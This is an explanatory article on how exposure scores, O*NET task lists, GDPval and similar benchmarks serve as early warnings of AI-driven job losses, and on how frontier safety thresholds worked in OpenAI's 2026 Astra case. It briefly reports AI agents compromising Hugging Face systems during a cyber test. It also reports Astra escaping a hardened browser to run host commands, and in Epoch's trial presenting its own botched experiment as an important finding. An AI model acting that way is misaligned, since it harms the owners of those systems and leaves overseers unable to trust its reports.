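# AI task benchmarks and usage data as early warnings of economic disruption

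## What task-level measures are, and what a safety threshold does

Task-level capability measures are estimates or records of which paid tasks artificial intelligence (AI) can do or people already use it for. Economists, AI developers and independent testers publish them. Some score occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Others compare a model's finished work with a professional's, or sort real chatbot conversations by the kind of work involved. These measures don't include the number of jobs, which government statisticians count using surveys and payroll records that reflect decisions employers have already made.

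That delay is why people look to task measures for a warning. If AI were about to cost many people their work, its growing ability should show up in some measure before layoffs and a drop in job openings do. That leaves open which measure would move first and who would be bound to act on it. For a few other dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, AI developers have published safety policies that name levels of ability at which the company must add protections or stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve listed job loss among the threats it covered.

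### Breaking an occupation into tasks

Much of this measurement relies on O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes 923 occupations, covering more than 55,000 jobs, and records the skills, knowledge and tasks each occupation involves. It groups its roughly 19,000 tasks into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 325 broader ones, then 41 very general ones, so a researcher can follow a single activity across many occupations.

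Each task belongs to exactly one occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if at least 67% of the people surveyed call it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are "supplemental".

O*NET's entry for *Interpreters and Translators* shows the uses and limits of such a list. It gives 17 tasks, eight of them core, with importance scores out of 100. Keeping information confidential scores highest, at 97, and translating messages aloud or in sign language scores 93. Reading a written text and rewriting it in another language, the task translation software most obviously does, scores only 68 and counts as supplemental, presumably because the entry groups translators with court, medical and sign-language interpreters.

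Suppose an assessor decides that AI can handle the seven tasks that are desk work on text: compiling terminology, consulting reference works, checking technical terms, gathering background on the content and audience, adapting software, proofreading, and rewriting written material. That is 41% of all the tasks, or 50% of the core ones. Neither figure measures how many hours the tasks take. A translator of technical manuals may spend most of the day on the task rated 68, while a hospital interpreter may never do it. Because the percentage averages such different jobs, it describes the work of hardly any individual translator or interpreter.

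The task list also goes out of date. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, under a quarter of the total, and newly emerging tasks for 49. A measure built on an old list will capture the tasks that AI takes over but tend to miss the ones it creates, such as checking AI-written drafts.

### Three kinds of measure

An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. A person or an AI model rates each task description against a written rubric. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) did this for the US economy, using mainly the task list described above, and found that jobs relying on programming and writing tended to be more exposed, while jobs relying on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. The method is cheap, covers nearly every occupation, and gives estimates before any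 employer has bought AI tools. But the paper defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact, whether positive or negative, so the score does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one.

Graded work tests give a model an assignment that a professional has done, and graders compare the results. GDPval, from the developer OpenAI, does this with professional tasks, and the Remote Labor Index does it with whole freelance projects. These tests give much better evidence of ability than judgements based on a description of the work, but they cover far fewer occupations. They also leave out much of what people do at work, because somebody has to be able to write the assignment down in full and hand it over.

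A usage index, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, regularly sorts real AI use by task and occupation. It can show that people have started using AI for a kind of work, which a test of ability can't. It usually can't show who the user was. A conversation about translating a contract might come from a translator working faster or from a law firm that would otherwise have hired one, and these have opposite implications for translators.

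### From tasks to jobs to the economy

Even perfect knowledge of which tasks AI does would not give the number of jobs lost. The hours of human work in an occupation equal the amount of output customers buy multiplied by the hours each unit takes:

$$L = Q \times h$$

If AI cuts the hours per unit, $h$, by 40%, total hours $L$ fall by 40% only if the quantity customers buy, $Q$, stays the same. If the work gets cheaper and customers buy two thirds more, $L$ is unchanged, and if they buy more than that, the occupation grows. Exposure scores and graded tests provide evidence about $h$ but not about $Q$.

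Labour displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or job openings because AI does work they would have done. Lost openings matter because a firm that stops hiring displaces people who don't appear in layoff counts.

Economic disruption is displacement, or falling wages, on a scale that harms a whole economy or a large group of workers. Displacement in a single occupation can fall far short of that. O*NET puts employment of interpreters and translators at 75,300 in 2024. If they all lost their work, it would be a calamity for them, but it would affect only about one American worker in 2,000. So a measure could be accurate for one occupation and still be a poor guide to the economy. Disruption would require losses in many occupations at once, or displaced people moving into other work in numbers large enough to lower pay there.

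### What makes a warning useful

Economists call a measure that moves before the outcome of interest a leading indicator. How far ahead it needs to move depends on the planned response. Three months' notice might be enough to extend unemployment benefits, but it would be too short for a retraining programme that takes two years to set up.

A measure can also fail as a warning by missing real job losses or raising false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 occupations will lose many jobs over the next few years. A measure that flags 40 occupations, including eight of those ten, has a recall of 80% (the share of real cases it catches) and a precision of 20% (the share of its alarms that are right). With a stricter cutoff that flags only ten occupations, five of them correctly, both precision and recall would be 50%. The better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed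 case. The rarer the losses are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false, even with a good measure.

An alarm that doesn't specify when the disruption should occur also can't be proven wrong. If an occupation has a high exposure score and employment holds up for three years, the score may have been wrong or merely early, and without a deadline nobody can tell which.

Four questions therefore apply to each measure: what it measures, when it would have given a warning using only information available at the time, what then happened to the workers concerned, and what else could explain that outcome. The last question is easy to skip, but employment in an exposed occupation can fall because interest rates rose or because firms hired too many people a few years earlier, and a measure that had flagged that occupation would then look accurate by coincidence.

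### How a capability threshold works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The framework centres on a threshold, which the company sets in advance so that it isn't deciding what counts as dangerous just before a launch.

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares several measures that a safety threshold could use. Computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Estimated risk, meaning the probability of a harm together with its size, is what people care about. Aviation regulators, who have decades of accident data, set limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI developers have almost no such data. Most frameworks use capability, which is more closely related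 to danger than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold used alone can miss how people will use a system after its release. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the working parts. It begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, one such account has a lone attacker using a model to break into military or industrial systems. (To get this treatment a risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure the capability behind it.)

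OpenAI derives two thresholds from the threat model. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and the company must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. "Critical" covers abilities that open up a new kind of danger, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, its rule is to "halt further development".

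OpenAI uses evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. It says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", the two properties in the example of the 100 occupations. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Experts can then run slower studies. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later get the model to do more. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

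A safety threshold had a serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was on hold. It also described a two-week pause in such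 training, but that followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, so the threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown.

OpenAI had acted on a suspicion, accepting that it might be wrong. By 1 September it had concluded that the suspicion was correct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

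The halt was partial throughout, as smaller-scale training went on under tighter controls. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had promised to bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

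## Scores of which occupations AI can affect, and how past forecasts turned out

Economists were scoring occupations by their tasks years before language models could do office work, so exposure scores have a longer track record than other task-level measures. Two early sets of scores are old enough to compare with what later happened to jobs. In 2007, Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, rated how easily employers could move each occupation's work abroad. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, rated how likely computers were to take over the work.

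### A forecast about offshoring

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable*, ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily they could be offshored, based mainly on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether doing it from a distance would make it worse. Unlike a janitor, for example, a data-entry clerk can work from anywhere. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable, or would be within a decade or two.

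Blinder wanted governments to prepare for offshoring. In the slides for a November 2007 talk, *How many U.S. jobs might be offshorable*, he argued that intelligent policy needed at least a crude estimate of the problem's size, and he predicted that the problem would eventually be very large.

Twelve years later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations. Those with high scores had grown neither faster nor slower than the rest, but the share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations Blinder rated easiest to send abroad. Blinder had correctly identified tasks that people could do from anywhere, but employers didn't hire the people he expected to do them.

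Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that gains when firms hire remotely, though the job counts come from the Census Bureau. Net job growth can also hide offshoring. If a third of programming work went to India while demand for software rose by half, the number of US programming jobs would hold steady. The data cover only the first of Blinder's two decades, and the second ends in 2027.

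### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013) built on Blinder's method in *The Future of Employment*. From 702 occupations, they picked the 70 they were most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do its tasks, assuming plenty of data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 otherwise.

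To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its inputs were nine O*NET ratings of things Frey and Osborne expected computers to find hard, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. From these ratings, $x$, the classifier computes an "automatability" value, $f(x)$, and turns it into a probability:

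$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

A value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a value of 2 gives 88%.

Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that the classifier could reproduce its makers' opinions, because they had no record of which occupations computers later took over to compare its predictions with.

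Finally, they added up employment in every occupation with a probability of at least 0.7. The total was 47% of US jobs, which they called potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which would mean by some time between 2023 and 2033.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the total depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.7, which is arbitrary. The share at high risk is 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. They also found some hand labels that look odd. For example, Frey and Osborne had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although part of that job is interviewing a client's staff. The final probabilities were also higher in occupations that needed more manual dexterity, which was supposed to be an obstacle to automation.

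A more basic objection came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that occupations labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Working from what individual workers reported doing, they put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. (Coelli and Borland think much of that gap comes from the coarser occupational groups in the workers' survey, which would mean that neither number is very solid.)

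### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Occupations that Frey and Osborne gave a higher probability of automation did grow more slowly. But most of that link disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation was routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. Economists had used that classification for a decade before Frey and Osborne, so the new scores added little for anyone who already knew that routine office work was at risk. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%.

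Later data look similar. In 2022, the think tank ITIF found a correlation of just 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021 (*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen*). Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, whom ITIF lists as the most at risk, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the least at risk.

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) ran a comparable check for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It used the OECD's own task-based scores, which, according to another OECD report, had put 14% of jobs at high risk on average and 10% in the United States. Over about a decade, employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk jobs. The scores therefore ranked occupations reasonably well, but they failed as a warning of economic disruption, because employment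 grew in all 21 countries and, according to the OECD's policy brief on the study, grew more in those with higher risk scores.

Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could take over 47% of the jobs of 2010 by 2033. That may still happen, but the jobs may not be the ones they had in mind. They expected drivers, clerks and factory workers to be replaced first and thought creative work was safe for decades. When researchers scored occupations again in 2023, this time by how much language models could affect them, writers ranked near the top.

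### Scoring occupations for language models

Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, from OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, produced those newer scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs for a task, with no loss of quality. The possible answers were:

- **No exposure (E0):** the model can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human interaction. The value is 0.
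- **Direct exposure (E1):** a chatbot alone can halve the time. The value is 1.
- **Exposure through added software (E2):** a chatbot alone can't, but someone could build a tool on top of the model that would. The value is 0.5, because building the tool takes further investment.

Tasks that need image tools count as E2. In an occupation's overall score, core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

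Take an invented occupation, festival officer, with five tasks:

| Task | Weight | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the programme notes | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 |
| Answer ticket holders' questions from the booking records | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 |
| Meet performers and show them the stage | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
| Summarise a 200-page visitor survey | 1 (supplemental) | E2 | 0.5 |
| Put up signs | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 |

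The weights add up to 8, so the exposure score is

$$\frac{2(1) + 2(0.5) + 2(0) + 1(0.5) + 1(0)}{8} = \frac{3.5}{8} \approx 44\%$$

The score falls to 25% if only direct exposure counts and rises to 62.5% if E2 tasks count in full. The survey task is E2 only because the rubric assumed a model that could take in at most 2,000 words at a time. Current models can read the whole survey, so a rater today would probably mark it E1, and the score would reach 50% even though festival officers' work had not changed.

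The national figures also vary widely depending on how E2 tasks are counted. When each E2 task counted as half, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, put the share of jobs with more than half their tasks exposed at 1.8% for a chatbot alone and just over 46% with likely software included. Most of the 46% therefore depends on guesses about products that nobody had yet built.

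The raters weren't experts in the jobs, either. The authors labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest, and GPT-4 rated every task separately. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 81% of the time on which tasks were directly exposed. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each marked only about 15% of tasks that way. When E2 tasks counted in full, 15 occupations were completely exposed according to the humans' ratings and 86 according to GPT-4's.

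The human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest direct exposure of any occupation, 76.5%. That is equivalent to 13 of the 17 tasks O*NET now lists, nearly twice the seven text tasks counted in the earlier example, so the raters presumably counted much spoken interpreting as exposed too.

### Testing the scores against unemployment

Employment can grow in an occupation while many of its workers lose their jobs, because other people replace them. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore tested exposure scores against unemployment insurance records from every US state for 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupational group, state and month they calculated

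$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{U}{U + E}$$

where $U$ is the number of people receiving benefits whose last job was in that group, and $E$ is the number employed in it.

Individually, the scores explained little of the variation in unemployment risk. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%, and the best, from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, explained 10.7%. The scores also differed widely from one another, with one typically explaining only about a tenth of the variation in another.

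Frank, Ahn and Moro then combined a dozen scores in one statistical model, each with its own weight. Together, the scores explained 29.8% of the variation. A baseline model using year, season, state and each group's skills and education explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%. They concluded that technology contributes to unemployment and that relying on any single score will mislead policymakers.

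The advice about single scores is sound, but the combined model is much less useful as a warning than its 75.5% suggests, since its weights come from the same decade of unemployment it was explaining. Frank, Ahn and Moro held back random portions of the data for testing, but a random month from 2014 is much easier to predict than next year. The records also sort workers into only 22 or so broad groups, so a dozen adjustable weights can largely fit whichever groups happened to have high unemployment.

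In the full model, Frey and Osborne's score unexpectedly has a negative weight, so a higher probability of computerisation goes with lower unemployment risk, other things equal. The language-model score also has a small negative weight. Weights are hard to interpret when the inputs overlap, but nobody in 2010 could have known to treat a higher score of Frey and Osborne's kind as a sign of lower risk.

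Those data end before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) extended the records to October 2025 and used the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of claiming benefits than, say, construction workers. That advantage shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

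The change began months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and about a year before the exposure ratings came out in March 2023, so the ratings could not have been used to predict it. Counting only from the launch hides this earlier start and could make the change look like a success for the exposure score. Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the launch, while AI kept improving.

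Interest rates fit the timing better. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, and the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations moved with them. In an analysis that left out interest rates, exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch. That effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for exposed occupations being more sensitive to rates.

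This doesn't rule out an effect from AI. In California, Washington and Alaska, unemployment risk among computer and mathematical workers rose after the launch. Benefit records also miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits, and other studies have found falling employment among early-career workers.

### "Exposure was never a forecast"

The people who make these scores can answer that the checks against employment fault the scores for missing something they were never meant to predict. Blinder said he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes" in the mix of occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* contains no prediction of when anyone would build or adopt the tools it describes.

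That is a fair defence of the research, and Coelli and Borland allowed for it by asking only whether the scores had *any* power to explain job growth. But it fits less well with how people, sometimes including the researchers who produced them, have used the scores. Frey and Osborne also wrote that readers could treat their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-risk occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Coelli and Borland list studies that used the probabilities to predict job losses in Australia, Germany, Japan, South Africa and elsewhere, and a World Bank report that did so for 40 developing countries. In a preprint of their study, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) said that the Brookings Institution, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the OECD had used exposure scores to predict potential job losses.

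The same thing is happening to the newer scores. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses them to sort jobs by "automation potential", and treats the roughly 1% of jobs with complete exposure as ones AI could perform without much oversight. But the paper that introduced the rubric warned that high exposure doesn't necessarily mean AI can fully automate the work. Quartz (2026) cited the 80% figure in an article about what the collapse of manufacturing might teach white-collar workers, although that figure includes any job with at least a tenth of its tasks exposed.

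If this interpretation of exposure is right, a government needs to know at least whether employers are adopting the tools before it treats a high score as an alarm. Anthropic's "observed exposure" score provides part of this information by adding data on what people use its Claude models for.

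## GDPval: professional tasks graded by experts

Exposure scores are guesses based on task descriptions. Usage data is one way to improve on them, and giving a model the actual work is another. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a test it published in September 2025 that compares AI models with professionals.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decided which tasks were digital. They ended up with 44 occupations, including software developers, sales managers, and counter and rental clerks. Workers in these occupations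 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) called it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay off most. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That may be a good way to track AI companies' revenue, but total wages are the better guide for a warning about jobs, since a very lucrative field can employ few people.

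OpenAI then recruited professionals to write the tasks. It accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, and those it chose had 14 years' experience on average. For each task, they wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files needed, and supplied a finished product. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from those.

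Five tasks are very few for judging an occupation, because a single task can move its score by up to 20 percentage points. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, the models did especially well on tasks done by counter and rental clerks, shipping clerks, sales managers and software developers. A government that used these scores to decide which of these workers to help first would be relying on differences that might have reversed if one or two tasks had been different.

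### One task, from prompt to verdict

Brand and Burnham (2026) describe one public task in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, and a prospective client has asked for a quote. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet. It then submits an Excel file.

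A professional has already prepared a quote for the same client. The grader, who has worked in the relevant occupation, sees the request, the price list and both quotes without being told who made which. The grader then ranks one quote above the other or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

In the 2025 study, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. If a model's quotes won four comparisons, tied one and lost four, its win-or-tie rate on the task would be 5/9, or 56%. The headline figure averages these rates over all the tasks.

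Two expert graders judging the same work agreed about 71% of the time. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its work and look at each page before submitting it. Employers might value better formatting too, but the model didn't need to know more about the subject to make this gain.

### From 12% to 85%

Scores rose quickly. The table shows win-or-tie rates from the original study, Brand and Burnham's review, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which has the newest headline figures.

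| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.4% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (best at the time) | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

It is tempting to read 100% as human level and everything below it as a shortfall, but a second professional, exactly as good as the first, wouldn't score 100% either. The two would win equally often, so if a share $t$ of comparisons were ties, the second professional's win-or-tie rate would be

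$$\frac{1 + t}{2}$$

Ties made up 14% of GPT-5.2 Pro's comparisons and 21% of the standard GPT-5.2's. At those rates, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score between 57% and 61%, counting ties as wins. On this test, then, the best models went from somewhat worse than the professionals to clearly better between September 2025 and February 2026.

A loss also doesn't always mean that the work was useless. OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new expert preferred the model's version. About 29% of the sampled losses were bad or worse, and roughly 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, just under 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic, which would matter much more in some jobs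 than in others.

The newest models have no published headline GDPval score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Yet the announcement gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in an article on Astra's test scores.

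A similarly named ranking, GDPval-AA, compares AI models' outputs with each other and includes no human work. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks itself and has an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro at the time of Brand and Burnham's review, judge pairs of outputs from different models. It converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected share of wins. A rising GDPval-AA rating therefore means that a model beats other models more often, but it doesn't show whether any of them has caught up with a professional.

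### What checking the work costs

If you ignore quality, AI looks absurdly cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 did the public tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals and at about 1/474 of the cost. But somebody has to find out whether the work is any good, and redo it if it isn't. They modelled an expert who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short:

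$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time an expert needs to review the result, $H$ is the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and $w$ is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes, $H$ was 404 minutes and $w$ was 39%. The total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with the model as alone, far below the 90-fold ratio of $H$ to $M$. The cost falls by a factor of 1.18. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, these factors rise to 1.39 for speed and 1.63 for cost.

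By the same formula, and assuming the other times stayed the same, a task would take roughly 175 minutes with GPT-5.5, which has a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%. That is 2.3 times as fast as working alone. With a model that never lost, a task would take 113.5 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast, and almost all of that time would be spent on checking.

So even a perfect score would leave about 27% of the original human hours, as long as employers insist on a full review. If they trusted the model enough to stop checking, nearly all of those hours would go too. GDPval can't measure that decision, which probably matters more for jobs than the last ten points on the test.

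The calculation omits the time employers spend checking people's work, which makes AI look worse than it should. It also treats a catastrophic mistake like any other failure, even though such a mistake can cost far more than redoing the task, and this makes AI look better than it should. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argued that firms will hand over work when AI is cheaper than a person, not when a demonstration suggests it can do the job. The win-or-tie rate is only one of the factors that determine how much using AI costs.

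### What the tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that GDPval's tasks are too clean. The prompt and attached files contain everything the model needs, apart from what it can look up online. The model gets one attempt and can't ask a client to clarify the request or get feedback on a draft. It also doesn't have to know the company's policies or find the right file among hundreds.

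In the example above, someone had already worked out that the client wanted a quote, found the current price list, and noticed that WHO standards applied. Those steps might be a large part of a real account manager's job.

OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval leaves out work that relies on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. It also tested GPT-5 with prompts cut to an average of 42% of the original length, which left out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

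APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tries to fix part of the problem. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model works in a simulated office with duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers on unrelated clients, so it has to find what matters. There is still only one attempt and no client, however, and the tasks are shorter, at about two hours each. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, against 74% on GDPval. That gap can't be put down to the messy files alone, because Mercor selected tasks that models found hard, and an AI grader checks the answers against a list of required facts instead of comparing them with a person's work. (The Remote Labor Index, the third benchmark in the review, uses whole freelance projects, and its top score was 4%.)

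Later in 2026, Epoch AI tested models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions didn't meet the standard either.

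Epoch is one small research organisation, and it had dropped a chart-making task because AI could already do it, which lowers the score somewhat. Still, the models it tested are newer than the one that scored 84.9% on GDPval. They most likely look so much worse because Epoch's tasks required them to gather context and use judgement, and because its staff asked whether they could use the results without changes.

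### What a near-maximum score would forecast

OpenAI presents GDPval as something close to a leading indicator. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates, usage patterns and AI's contribution to GDP growth "lagging indicators", and argue that testing AI's ability directly lets people judge its economic relevance "ahead of widespread adoption". They leave open whether AI will automate particular tasks, replace whole occupations or create new kinds of work, and they do not forecast job losses. They also note that earlier technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy.

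OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) offers a small test of whether GDPval predicts adoption by businesses. Departments where a new model, GPT-5.6, had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most capable models faster. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 15% of the time if there were no link. Usage growth also doesn't show job losses, since the people sending the requests are still employed.

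Brand and Burnham expect that a score near the maximum, such as 98%, would change how people do these jobs without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding tools. That seems right for a model that can do only what GDPval tests. The hours saved would depend on how much of the working week consists of assignments that someone can write down and hand over, which GDPval doesn't measure. If that share were 40%, and the time for those assignments fell by 58% (the saving in human time that the formula gives at GPT-5.5's score), total hours per unit of output would fall by 23%. If the share were 80%, they would fall by 46%. Customers might also buy more once the work gets cheaper, so total hours worked might fall by less.

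OpenAI also never set a score that would count as a warning. If it had chosen the 57% to 61% that an equally good professional would get, the warning would have come by February 2026, for 44 occupations at once and with no date by which to expect job losses. Employment records since then cover less than a year.

GDPval scores are also nearing the maximum. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version built to do better on hard problems, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5, so differences of a few points may no longer mean much. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work used for comparison with work from increasingly strong models, so that the test never reaches a limit. That would keep the ranking useful, but the score would no longer compare models with people, and that comparison is the main reason to use GDPval as a warning about jobs.

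### Whether ability arrives suddenly

A test gives useful notice only if scores climb for a while before AI can do the work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group studied this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). In a "crashing wave", AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves steadily across many tasks. A crashing wave could leave the affected workers with almost no warning while the average score across all occupations hardly moved.

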